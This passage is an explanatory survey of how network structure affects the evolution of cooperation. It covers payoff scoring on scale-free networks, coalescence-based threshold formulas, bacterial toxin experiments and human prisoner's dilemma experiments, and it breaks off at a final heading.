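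A defecting hub whose leaves all defect can switch to cooperation only if it has a cooperating neighbour to copy, such as another hub. Suppose four hubs are all tied to one another and each has ten leaves. Three hubs and their leaves cooperate, while the fourth hub and its leaves defect. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5, each cooperating hub earns 12 and the defecting hub earns 4.5. If the defecting hub compares itself with a cooperating hub, it switches to cooperation with probability 7.5/(13 × 1.5), or about 0.38. After switching, it earns 3 from the other hubs while its defecting leaves earn 1.5 each, so the leaves start to copy it and eventually everyone cooperates.

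If the defecting hub had been tied to only one cooperating hub, it would have earned 1 after switching, less than its leaves, and would probably have switched back. Ties between hubs therefore help cooperation spread, which is consistent with the difference between the original and the swapped networks.

The four-hub example also depends on the cost of cooperating. In the donation game, the hub that has just switched earns 3b − 13c and its leaves earn b, so they copy it only if b is more than 6.5 times c. Santos and colleagues likewise found that a loss from being exploited (S below 0) threatened cooperation more than a high temptation to defect did.

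In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007) studied the weak prisoner's dilemma on networks of 4,000 players with an average of four ties each. The researchers let the population settle for at least 5,000 generations and then tracked each player for another 10,000. Some players always cooperated, some always defected, and the rest kept switching. On Barabási–Albert networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single connected group that contained the hubs. On random networks with only moderate differences in degree, they often formed several separate groups, which exposed more of them to players who switched.

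At values of b just above 1, the random networks had more permanent cooperators than the scale-free ones, but at moderate values they had fewer. The last permanent cooperators on the random networks disappeared abruptly at b = 2, while some remained on the scale-free networks above that value. If a network grows while its members are playing, cooperation can be common even when some hubs defect.

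### Totals, averages and the cost of a tie

The main objection to these results is that hubs earn more because they play more often. With b = 2, c = 1 and eight of its ten leaves cooperating, the cooperating hub from the earlier example earns 16 − 10 = 6 in total. A defecting leaf earns 2, so it may copy the hub. But the hub earns only 0.6 per tie, while the leaf earns 2. If players compare average payoffs per tie, the leaf does not copy the hub, and the hub may copy the leaf.

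Making the hub larger would not raise its average payoff above the defector's, because a cooperator's average payoff can never exceed b − c, which is 1 here, while a defector whose only tie is to a cooperating hub always earns b. On a regular network, everyone has the same number of ties, so using averages instead of totals cannot change who has the higher score.

Wu and colleagues tested this on Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 players. When they replaced total payoffs with averages and kept proportional imitation, cooperators almost vanished for b above 1.4, and the results resembled those for the random regular network. They also tried average payoffs with two other copying rules. When players copied the best scorer, cooperation fell quickly as b increased and stayed low over a wide range. Under a Fermi rule with little noise, cooperators died out above a certain value of b. Scale-free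 networks had no clear advantage over random regular ones under either rule.

In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) kept total payoffs but charged each player an amount h for every tie in every round. This charge is plausible because relationships take effort to build and maintain. The table shows how it affects the hub with ten leaves, eight of which cooperate.

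| Method of scoring | Cooperating hub | Defecting leaf | Can the leaf copy the hub? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Total payoff, with h = 0.3 | 3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Total payoff, with h = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| Average payoff per tie | 0.6 | 2 | No |

The leaf can copy the hub only if 6 − 10h is greater than 2 − h, which means h must be below 4/9.

Masuda simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma with proportional imitation among 5,000 players with eight ties on average, comparing scale-free (Barabási–Albert) networks with random regular ones. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1, minus a charge h for taking part in the game. When h was below 0.24, hubs earned the most and cooperation was higher on the scale-free networks. At h = 0.3, the scale-free networks had more cooperators only if the temptation to defect was no higher than 1.4. At h = 0.6, this limit was 1.1, and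 at h = 1 the scale-free networks had no advantage.

At charges of about 2 or more, the scale-free networks again appeared to have more cooperators only because the population had hardly changed. After 5,000 generations, about half the population still cooperated, as at the start. Players with few ties lost the least and rarely copied anyone, and some kept their initial strategy for more than 300,000 generations. Masuda expects cooperation to fall eventually.

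Subtracting a fixed payoff for each tie is the same as subtracting a constant from every entry in the payoff matrix. On regular networks, this lowers everyone's total by the same amount and has no effect under proportional imitation. On irregular networks, it lowers hubs' totals more than leaves', so a researcher who sets the payoff for mutual defection to zero for convenience has also made an assumption about the value of having ties. Maciejewski and colleagues treat such a constant as harmless, which is correct for average payoffs but correct for totals only if everyone has the same number of encounters.

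### When totals make sense

*Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (2021) states that there is "no canonical way" to define an individual's overall payoff when degrees differ. Maciejewski and colleagues defend totals, arguing that averaging changes the game itself. In the example with ten leaves, a cooperating leaf gives up 1 but raises the hub's average by only 0.2. The hub lowers its own average by only 0.1 for each leaf it helps, and the leaf receives 2. With totals, every cooperator gives up 1 to provide 2, and hubs do so more often.

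Total payoffs suit settings in which each encounter adds something useful, such as food for raising offspring. Average payoffs are more suitable if people judge a behavior by how well it works in a typical encounter, or if hubs have to divide a fixed amount of time among their contacts. The large advantage of scale-free networks therefore applies to populations in which extra ties bring extra net income and individuals copy those with the highest total.

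The cost of cooperating can also be the same however many people benefit, as when someone publishes useful information. In *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009) study games in which benefits may be proportional to players' costs. They show that differences in the number of ties can then make the game itself unequal among players.

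Maciejewski and colleagues also drop the assumption that hubs can play all their neighbours before anyone changes strategy. In their model, a random individual either plays one random neighbour or compares its accumulated payoff with a neighbour's. Whenever it copies a neighbour, its payoff resets to zero. In the donation game, cooperation peaked at roughly three comparisons per encounter on scale-free networks and at one per encounter on lattices. Scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices when encounters were relatively rare, but the difference almost disappeared when encounters were much more frequent than comparisons.

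The two kinds of network become similar because inequality also develops on the lattice. A player that happens to have more encounters accumulates a higher payoff, which makes it less likely to copy a neighbour and so lose that payoff. Its lead then tends to grow, although it has no more neighbours than anyone else.

### Which lattice results carry over

Clusters still protect cooperators on irregular networks, even if they are no longer compact patches in physical space. One example is the connected group of hubs that Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2018) finds another on scale-free networks with many triangles. Individuals in such a network can be placed in an abstract space where those close together are likely to be tied. Cooperators form clusters in this space, which shield them from defectors much as clusters on a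 lattice do.

The timing of updates also has little effect on these networks, at least under proportional imitation. Santos and colleagues found no qualitative difference between synchronous and asynchronous updating on their networks. The copying rule still matters in both cases.

Results for particular games are less transferable. Under proportional imitation, a lattice usually lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game and has little effect in most prisoner's dilemmas. On Barabási–Albert networks, when individuals compare total payoffs, the same kind of rule eliminates defectors throughout the snowdrift region and sustains cooperators in many more prisoner's dilemmas. When they compare average payoffs, most of this difference disappears, at least in the weak prisoner's dilemma. One therefore cannot predict even the direction of the effect in the snowdrift game from a lattice study without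 knowing the network's degrees and how individuals compare payoffs.

Cooperation can be harder to sustain on a lattice when individuals have many neighbours. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, report that this problem remains on networks where some individuals have many more ties than others. When the average number of ties was high, cooperation survived on these networks only if individuals could change whom they were tied to.

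## Calculating the outcome on any network

The rule b/c > k applies only when everyone has the same number of neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) presents a formula that works for any pattern of ties, including ties of unequal strength. For the donation game under weak selection, the formula gives the exact benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection favours cooperation.

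In the main model, strategies spread by death-birth updating. An individual's payoff is the average over its ties, weighted by their strength, so individuals with many ties do not earn more simply by playing more often. A stronger tie also gives a neighbour a better chance of filling the place left by a death.

### Tracing strategies backwards

Suppose first that payoffs have no effect. In that case, each individual got its strategy from a random neighbour, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. This line of descent, traced back in time, is a *random walk*, which moves at each step from one individual to a random neighbour. If ties differ in strength, the walk follows each tie with a probability proportional to its strength.

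Two such walks, starting from different individuals, eventually meet at a common ancestor. The *coalescence time* τ_ij is the average number of steps before the walks from i and j meet, when one of the two, chosen at random, moves at each step. It is zero if i and j are the same individual. For every other pair,

τ_ij = 1 + ½ (average of τ_kj over the neighbours k of i) + ½ (average of τ_ik over the neighbours k of j).

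The 1 is the step about to happen, and there is one average for each of the two walks that might move. Each pair of individuals has one equation, and on a connected network the equations have exactly one solution.

Two individuals with a short coalescence time have a recent common ancestor, so they tend to have the same strategy. Allen and colleagues show that if a population starts with one cooperator in a random position and payoffs have no effect, the coalescence time τ_ij equals the expected time, measured in deaths, that i and j spend with different strategies before one strategy takes over.

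### The condition for cooperation

Let t_n be the average coalescence time between the two ends of a random walk of n steps. The starting individual is chosen with probability proportional to its number of ties, or to their total strength if they are unequal. Without selection, this is also the probability that a new type starting there would take over. The chance that a single cooperator takes over is then

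ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/2N)[b(t_3 − t_1) − c t_2],

where w is the strength of selection. If t_3 is greater than t_1, selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds

(b/c)* = t_2/(t_3 − t_1).

The formula compares a cooperator with its partners' partners, two steps away, because it competes with them under death-birth updating. Let T be the expected time until one strategy takes over. An individual n steps from the cooperator shares the cooperator's strategy for an average time of T − t_n.

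- The cooperator pays c for the whole time T and receives b from a neighbour for a time T − t_1.
- Its competitor, two steps away, pays c for a time T − t_2. The competitor's own neighbours are three steps from the cooperator, so it receives b for a time T − t_3.

Subtracting one payoff from the other cancels T. The cooperator's extra cost is c t_2, and its extra benefit is b(t_3 − t_1).

Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, contrast this with the spread of news. A person can pass on news equally well whatever their other contacts have heard. In a game, a neighbour's payoff depends on that neighbour's other contacts, and the payoff affects how likely others are to copy the neighbour.

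### Checking the formula by hand

On a regular network, coalescence times follow the same two rules as the earlier "gaps" in relatedness, so t_1 = N − 1 and t_2 = N − 2. A two-step walk is back at its start with probability 1/k, which gives t_3 = N − 3 + N/k. The threshold is

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2),

as Taylor and colleagues found.

The smallest irregular network on which selection can favour cooperation is a line of four individuals, A–B–C–D. The two at the ends have one neighbour each and the two in the middle have two. To find τ_AB, we consider which walk moves first. If A's walk does, it must go to B, so the walks meet. If B's walk does, it goes to A and meets A's walk half the time, and otherwise goes to C. This gives τ_AB = 1 + ¼τ_AC, and the other equations follow in the same way.

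| Pair | Equation | Coalescence time |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, or C and D | 1 + ¼τ_AC | 15/7 |
| B and C | 1 + ½τ_AC | 23/7 |
| A and C, or B and D | 1 + ½τ_BC + ¼τ_AB + ¼τ_AD | 32/7 |
| A and D | 1 + τ_AC | 39/7 |

A one-step walk is equally likely to follow any of the three ties, so t_1 = (15/7 + 23/7 + 15/7)/3 = 53/21. A two-step walk returns to its start with probability 2/3 and otherwise ends two places away, so t_2 = 32/21. The ends of a three-step walk are A and B or C and D with probability 1/2, B and C with probability 5/12, and A and D with probability 1/12, which gives t_3 = 61/21. The threshold is therefore

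(b/c)* = 32/(61 − 53) = 4.

The average number of neighbours on this line is 1.5, so using the average as k would have made the threshold much too low. If A and D are also joined, the line becomes a ring on which everyone has two neighbours, so N/k − 2 is zero and no benefit is large enough.

### Stars and spite

Selection cannot favour cooperation in the donation game on a star either. Every walk on a star alternates between the hub and a leaf, so one-step and three-step walks both have the hub at one end and a leaf at the other, and t_3 = t_1. When the hub dies, the leaves compete with one another. They have all received the same benefit from the hub, but those that cooperated have also borne a cost.

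On some networks t_3 is smaller than t_1, which makes the threshold negative. Selection then opposes cooperation but can favour *spite*, paying a cost to harm someone else. In a well-mixed population of 100 the threshold is −99, so an individual that pays 1 to harm another has an advantage only if the harm exceeds 99.

Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals, generated by ten different models. The threshold was positive for 71 per cent of these networks, and selection favoured spite on most of the others. Of the 853 possible connected networks of seven individuals, 400 had a positive threshold and 450 had a negative one. Selection favoured neither cooperation nor spite on the remaining three.

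Cooperation became harder, and eventually impossible, as the average number of ties increased. But networks with the same average often had very different thresholds, as did some small networks with the same individual numbers of ties. Another researcher had proposed replacing k with the average number of ties of a random neighbour. This average gave a reasonable estimate of the threshold for many of the random networks, but thresholds still varied considerably among networks where it was the same.

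### Strong ties between pairs

Cooperation does best where individuals have a strong tie to one partner. If an individual picks a neighbour at random, in proportion to tie strength, and that neighbour picks in the same way, p is the probability that the neighbour picks the first individual. For many large networks, the threshold is approximately 1 divided by a weighted average of p across individuals. If everyone has k equal ties, p is 1/k and the threshold is about k. The approximation fails on a star, where every tie involves the hub.

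Suppose everyone in a large population has one partner with a tie of strength s and four other neighbours with ties of strength 1. The threshold is then (s + 4)²/(s² + 4). It is 5 when s = 1, as expected for five equal ties, but about 1.9 when s = 10. The threshold falls because a cooperator's main partner is likely to copy it, and the partner's cooperation then mainly benefits the cooperator.

Strong ties can support cooperation even when everyone interacts with everyone else. In a population of 100 where each individual's tie to one partner is 100 times as strong as its other ties, the threshold is about 4.1. A positive threshold exists only if that tie is more than 12 times as strong as the others.

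Dividing a population into small groups has a similar effect. Allen and colleagues studied groups with ties of strength 1 inside them and much weaker ties between them. As the ties between equal groups become very weak, the threshold approaches the one for a regular network in which k is the group size minus one. For a population of 100, that limit is 2,401 with two groups of 50, 10.8 with ten groups of 10, and 1 with fifty pairs. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends the idea of an effective number of neighbours to networks in which everyone's ties have the same total strength.

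Because tie strength matters, a threshold calculated from a list of contacts alone can be misleading. When Allen and colleagues counted every recorded association among Grevy's zebras, the resulting network was dense and behaved like a well-mixed population. A network built from the same data could support cooperation once they gave much more weight to pairs that associated more often than chance would predict.

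### Joining networks that do not support cooperation

A small change to a network can have a large effect on the threshold. No benefit is large enough to favor cooperation on a single star, but joining the hubs of two large, equal stars lowers the threshold to 5/2. If many large stars have all their hubs joined to one another, the threshold approaches 3/2, which is less than the average number of ties (close to 2). None of the 1.3 million random networks had a positive threshold below its average number of ties.

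The threshold can also depend heavily on how payoffs are scored, as the two joined stars show. Allen and colleagues give a second formula for total payoffs, which lowers the threshold for two large joined stars from 5/2 to almost 1. When one hub dies, the other hub competes with the dead hub's leaves to replace it, and a cooperating hub with many cooperating leaves easily outscores them. This agrees with the earlier simulations in which individuals compared totals. On the line of four, both methods give a threshold of 4.

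Fotouhi and colleagues also joined dense groups, in which every member is tied to every other. Selection favours spite in one such group on its own. The table shows the approximate threshold when several large groups of n members are joined in different ways.

| Arrangement | Approximate threshold | With n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups joined by one tie | n² | 10,000 |
| Two groups joined through one intermediary | 2n²/5 | 4,000 |
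| Two groups joined through a chain of two intermediaries | 4n | 400 |
| Ten groups joined to one shared intermediary | 5n/4 | 125 |
| Ten groups joined in a ring | 5n/4 | 125 |

Selection can favour cooperation once the groups are joined, but the benefit may still have to be unrealistically large. Even in the best of these arrangements, it must be more than 125 times the cost. With joined stars, the required benefit-to-cost ratio stays low however many leaves they have.

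### What a low threshold leaves out

A network with a lower threshold does not always give a cooperator a better chance of taking over. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) compares networks of 50 individuals and concludes that the threshold alone does not determine this chance.

In a regular network of 100 individuals with four neighbours each, t_2 is 98 and t_3 − t_1 is 23. In a network of the same size made of two stars with 49 leaves each, joined at their hubs, t_2 is about 4.8 and t_3 − t_1 is about 1.9. Selection therefore favours cooperation when b/c exceeds 4.3 on the regular network and 2.5 on the stars. With b = 3 and c = 1, it favours cooperation only on the stars. With b = 6 and c = 1, it favours cooperation on both, but it raises a cooperator's chance of taking over about six times as much on the regular network. The effect is smaller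 on the stars because individuals two steps apart soon have the same strategy, and selection can act only while competitors' strategies differ.

The threshold for the donation game also determines the outcome of other two-player games, if the question is whether a single A-player is more likely to take over than a single B-player. The condition is

σa_AA + a_AB > a_BA + σa_BB, where σ = [(b/c)* + 1]/[(b/c)* − 1].

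In the earlier stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, this becomes 4σ > 3 + 3σ, or σ > 3. Stag hunting then has the better chance only on networks where the donation-game threshold is positive and below 2. A large cluster of joined stars meets this condition, but two joined stars do not.

### Weak selection and the size of the calculation

The formula is exact only when payoffs have a very small effect on reproduction. Allen and colleagues tested it by simulation on several kinds of network with 100 individuals, running 500,000 trials for each setting. The predicted thresholds were still highly accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5 per cent, a reduction that other researchers had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

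A similar shortcut probably doesn't exist for strong selection. Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak proved in 2015 that, for selection of any strength, no efficient general method can determine which strategy succeeds on a given network unless P = NP. That equality would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. Efficient methods can still exist for special cases, such as star networks.

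Even under weak selection, the calculation grows quickly with population size because there is one equation for every pair of individuals. A population of 100 requires 4,950 equations, and one of 5,000 requires about 12.5 million. With the standard method of solving them, doubling the population multiplies the work by about 64.

Approximate methods are much faster when most individuals have few ties. On a 2011 laptop, Allen and colleagues needed 12 seconds for 1,000 individuals with four ties on average and two minutes for 2,000. The limit on population size therefore depends on the method, although Wang and colleagues state that a personal laptop lacks the memory for populations of about 1,000. The largest population Wang and colleagues found in the literature had about 5,000 members, while a laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000.

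That largest population is a social network from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of residents of a Massachusetts town. It has 5,253 people with an average of 6.5 ties to family, friends and co-workers. The calculation took about three and a half hours on a computing cluster and gave a threshold of 7.96.

### Groups, changing games and changing ties

Wang and colleagues explain that applying the calculation to a new network only requires solving the same equations again. A new game changes how the coalescence times enter the condition, and may require the time for three walks to meet instead of two. A new rule for copying strategies requires deriving everything from the beginning.

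**Group interactions.** Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, apply the method to the kind of group game that Flores and colleagues studied on lattices, in which each individual forms a group with its neighbours and r multiplies the contributions. On a star under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if r is greater than 4. A leaf competes only with other leaves, and all of them receive the same share from the hub's group. A cooperating leaf pays c in that group and another c in the group it forms with the hub, where its own contribution returns rc/2 to it. It therefore does better than a defecting leaf if rc/2 is greater than 2c.

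Wang and Su also report that the threshold was between 0 and 30 on about 99 per cent of the 12,111 networks with three to eight individuals. This figure overstates how easily cooperation overcomes a social dilemma, because no group in these networks has more than eight members, and so every contributor gets back more than it contributed when r is above 8. The same is true in a leaf's own group on the star when r is above 2.

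In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) let the game between two neighbours depend on their past actions. For example, mutual cooperation might lead to a donation game with a larger benefit, while any defection leads to one with a smaller benefit. They found that letting the game change favoured cooperation in donation games, but not in snowdrift games or two-player public goods games.

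**Overlapping networks.** People can belong to several networks at once. *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (Masuda, 2026) models two linked networks. Individuals play a prisoner's dilemma on one, while two opinions compete on the other, where one opinion has a built-in advantage. Linking the networks increased the chance that cooperation would take over in many of the cases studied.

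*Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions* considers populations in which individuals interact with different neighbours at different times. Strategies still spread along a fixed network, which links any two individuals who ever interact. Selection again favours cooperators if they earn more on average than a random individual two steps away, but the calculation must also include when each interaction takes place.

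The rule for dividing the gains from cooperation can affect both how much people cooperate and who benefits. Joshua Plotkin and colleagues found in a *Nature* study, described by Penn Today, that cooperation tends to benefit individuals with more connections. Some rules increase cooperation by concentrating wealth, so the rule that produces the most cooperation may also produce more inequality.

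## Experiments with bacteria and people

Experimenters can test the effect of population structure by studying the same organisms with and without mixing. They can grow bacteria in a shaken flask or on an undisturbed plate, and they can change people's partners every round or keep them fixed. The bacterial results agree well with spatial models. The human results are less clear, partly because people do not seem to choose their moves by the rules that most models assume.

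### Toxin producers in liquid and in agar

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make *colicins*, proteins that kill other *E. coli*. The producing strain is immune to its own colicin, but a cell has to burst to release it, and carrying the necessary genes slows growth. Only a small fraction of the cells burst, and the rest benefit if the toxin kills competitors.

Chao and Levin (1981) grew toxin-producing bacteria with sensitive bacteria in liquid culture, where cells and toxin mix freely, and in soft agar, a jelly that holds each cell's descendants together in a colony. Rare producers became rarer in the liquid but could increase in the agar. *Spatial structure*, a review of research on microbial communities, explains that in a mixed culture the non-producers share the benefits of the killing without making the toxin. In agar, the toxin stays concentrated near the producers,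 which have the vacated space to themselves.

In a lattice model that Benjamin Kerr and colleagues published in 2002, a strain fills an empty site with a probability equal to its share of the neighbourhood, so the strains differ only in how often they die. When the model selects an occupied site, a producer there dies with probability 1/3 and a sensitive cell with probability 1/4 + (3/4)f, where f is the share of neighbouring sites that producers occupy. Sensitive cells therefore die more often than producers only when producers occupy more than one-ninth of the neighbouring sites.

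If the neighbourhood is the whole population, sensitive cells die more often than producers only when f, the fraction of neighbours that are producers, exceeds 1/9, so producers that start below that share decline. If each cell has eight neighbours, a sensitive cell next to a single producer has f equal to 1/8 and dies with probability 0.344, slightly more than the producer's 0.333. A rare producer can therefore spread in its own neighbourhood, although sensitive cells elsewhere are unaffected.

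Spatial structure can also protect sensitive bacteria, depending on how large each strain's patches are. If the two strains occupy large separate patches, the toxin may reach only the cells along the boundary. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* notes that earlier experiments at large spatial scales agree with this prediction.

### Three strains on a plate

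Kerr and colleagues added a third strain, which resists the colicin. Resistance slows growth because it alters proteins that the cell also uses to take up nutrients. In a day of direct competition, the resistant strain completed 0.59 times as many doublings as the sensitive strain in liquid and 0.73 times as many on plates, but about 1.9 times as many as the producers in both settings. Producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow producers, as in rock-paper-scissors.

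The researchers started each plate with droplets of pure culture at 31 points in a hexagonal pattern. They chose the strain at each point at random, with probability 1/2 for the sensitive strain and 1/4 for each of the other two. Every 24 hours, or about ten generations, they transferred a sample to fresh medium. They ran three replicates in each environment and matched the number of cells in the flask to the number on the plates.

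| Environment | Daily transfer | Result within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Static plate | Pressed once onto velvet, then a fresh plate pressed onto the velvet, which preserved the pattern | All three strains remained abundant |
| Mixed plate | Pressed onto the velvet four times at different angles | Much the same as in the flask |
| Shaken flask | A small sample of the liquid moved to a new flask | Producers and sensitive cells fell below detectable levels, and resistant cells remained |

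The mixed plate served as a control. Bacteria may grow differently in liquid and on a surface, so comparing only the flask and the static plate could not show that mixing caused the difference in diversity. The mixed plate had the same surface and medium as the static one, and diversity still collapsed.

Photographs of the static plates showed patches of resistant cells advancing into patches of producers, and producers advancing into patches of sensitive cells. The boundary between sensitive and resistant patches was not visible because the two look alike, but the number of sensitive cells did not steadily fall, which suggests that they were displacing resistant cells. With mixing, producers reached sensitive cells everywhere and eliminated them. Resistant cells then outgrew the producers, and no sensitive cells remained to displace the resistant ones.

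The result held when Kerr and colleagues changed the starting proportions of the strains and their initial pattern. They stopped after a week, or about 66 generations, because many new resistant mutants had arisen from the sensitive strain. The experiment therefore does not show whether coexistence would have lasted longer. In their simulations on a lattice of 62,500 sites, coexistence lasted for at least 10,000 turnovers of the population over a substantial range of death rates, but it failed if resistance reduced fitness too much or too little.

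### How much mixing is too much

The static plate and the flask are near opposite ends of the range from no mixing to complete mixing. In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) studied the range between them using a model in which individuals move around. All three types survive at low mobility, but only one survives above a critical value. The change is sharp, so a small increase in mobility near that value can determine whether all three types survive.

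At low mobility, the three types form rotating spirals, in which each type advances into the one it beats. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), a review, explains that the spirals grow as mobility increases, and that the population loses its diversity once they outgrow the lattice. The three types could therefore coexist in a large habitat but not in a small one, even if individuals move equally fast in both.

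A population can behave as if it were well-mixed even when its members are far from equally likely to meet one another. On Kerr and colleagues' mixed plates, the bacteria stayed in place for about ten generations between transfers, yet the outcome was close to that in the flask.

### People on a small lattice

In human experiments, players sit at separate computers and a program assigns them positions on a virtual network. For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group occupied a 4-by-4 lattice with wrapped edges, so everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups, the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds. In the other ten, the program moved everyone to a new random position each round.

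Each player chose one move to play against all four neighbours. Two cooperators each earned €0.30 per encounter, and two defectors each earned €0.10. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. This is a donation game with a benefit of €0.30 and a cost of €0.10, plus a fixed €0.10 for each encounter. After every round, players saw their neighbours' moves and total payoffs.

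In the first round, 70.0 per cent of players with fixed neighbours cooperated, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with changing ones. Cooperation then declined in both treatments, with no significant difference between them after a correction for comparing many rounds. Stable clusters of cooperators did not form.

Death-birth models would not have predicted lasting cooperation here, because the benefit was only three times the cost and the exact threshold for 16 players with four neighbours each is seven times the cost. The result counts more against models in which players copy the best scorer. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated that rule with the error rates of their players, fixed and changing neighbours gave almost the same result, because random changes broke up the clusters.

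### Larger lattices and unequal networks

Clusters may be hard to form in a group of 16. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) therefore put 169 students on a 13-by-13 lattice, each with eight neighbours. They followed Nowak and May's simulations as closely as they could. Players earned 7 cents for mutual cooperation, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing when the other player defected. These payoffs give a weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 10/7, about 1.43.

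The same players took part in three stages, with fixed neighbours for 47 rounds, new neighbours every round for 60 rounds, and then a new set of fixed neighbours for 58 rounds. In the first stage, cooperation fell from above 50 per cent and levelled off after about 25 rounds. It fluctuated around 20 per cent in the second stage, then started at 32 per cent in the third and declined again. Once the initial declines in the first and third stages ended, cooperation was about the same in all three, so fixed neighbours encouraged people to try cooperating but had no lasting effect.

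*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) used the same payoffs, in experimental currency, with 1,229 high-school students in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with neighbours who changed every round.

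Cooperation fell almost identically on both networks, quickly from about 60 per cent to 40 per cent and then more slowly to around 30 per cent. In the stage with changing neighbours, cooperation was already low at the start. Players with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than others, although there were too few such players for a precise comparison.

This result contradicts the expectation that hubs would make cooperation common. But that expectation applies mainly when players compare total payoffs, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues instead showed players their neighbours' payoffs per tie.

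### What people respond to

At first, 62 per cent of the choices in Traulsen and colleagues' fixed groups fitted Nowak and May's rule of copying the best scorer. But a player who chooses at random between two moves will match the rule half the time, so if 38 per cent of choices broke it, 76 per cent could have been random and only 24 per cent true imitation. The share of choices that broke the rule fell by about 4 per cent of its value each round, which under the same assumption implies about 70 per cent imitation by the end.

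In an experiment by Grujić and colleagues, more than 70 per cent of moves were consistent with copying the best-scoring neighbour. To test whether this agreement could be due to chance, they shuffled the players' positions in the data a thousand times, keeping each person's sequence of moves, and found about as much apparent imitation. In questionnaires afterwards, nobody reported having copied a neighbour in this way. When the researchers simulated the imitation rule with the same lattice and payoffs, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100 per cent, never at the low level they had observed in the experiment.

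They found a different pattern, which they call *moody conditional cooperation*. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the third stage, they were more likely than not to continue if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate next, and slightly less likely still if many neighbours had cooperated. These players may have been exploiting cooperative neighbours.

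Not everyone behaved this way. Grujić and colleagues classified players by how often they cooperated, whatever their neighbours did.

| Type of player | Fixed neighbours, first stage | Changing neighbours | Fixed neighbours, third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or mostly cooperated | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Always or mostly defected | 41 | 74 | 69 |

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that players' moves depended in the same way on their neighbours' moves and their own last move. The largest payoff difference that players could see in their neighbourhood did not help predict their next move.

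If people respond to their neighbours' moves and not to payoffs, network structure may have little effect on the level of cooperation. Suppose each player cooperates with probability p + qf, where f is the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the last round. On a regular network, the average of f over all players equals x, the share of the population that cooperated in that round, because every player has the same number of neighbours. The expected share of cooperators in the next round is therefore p + qx, however the cooperators are arranged.

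Clustering can have some effect when a player's own last move also matters. For example, if players cooperate with probability 0.4 + 0.4f after cooperating and 0.2 after defecting, the share of cooperators settles at about 29 per cent with random partners. An assortment of 0.1 raises it only to about 31 per cent. Clusters would help more if players copied high earners, because others would then copy successful cooperators.

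*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. The model combined constant cooperators, constant defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and produced the same level of cooperation in a well-mixed population and on very different networks. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test this prediction, and their results support it.

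It is less certain that people ignore payoffs altogether. Traulsen and colleagues found that players were more likely to switch when a neighbour using the other move had done much better. This result is hard to interpret because a neighbour's payoff depends on how many people cooperate nearby, so a response to moves can look like a response to payoffs. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the 400 students' choices and found that the students updated their strategies in the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or changing. In the 169-player experiment, by contrast, when neighbours changed every round, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated became less likely to do so again as more of their neighbours cooperated. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues took this as a sign that people with fixed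 neighbours were reciprocating.

*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, by Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, compares the main experiments and is subtitled "Conditional cooperation and payoff irrelevance". But *Do people imitate when making decisions?* reports evidence that payoffs can matter. Its experiment used 4-by-4 lattices and 50 rounds, and varied whether players saw their neighbours' payoffs or only their moves. Players who saw the payoffs tended to imitate more successful neighbours, especially when the difference in payoff was large. This design separates imitation from conditional cooperation better than a statistical analysis of players who all see payoffs. The models' assumption about imitation may therefore fail in some settings and hold partly in others.

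### Stable cooperation on a ring

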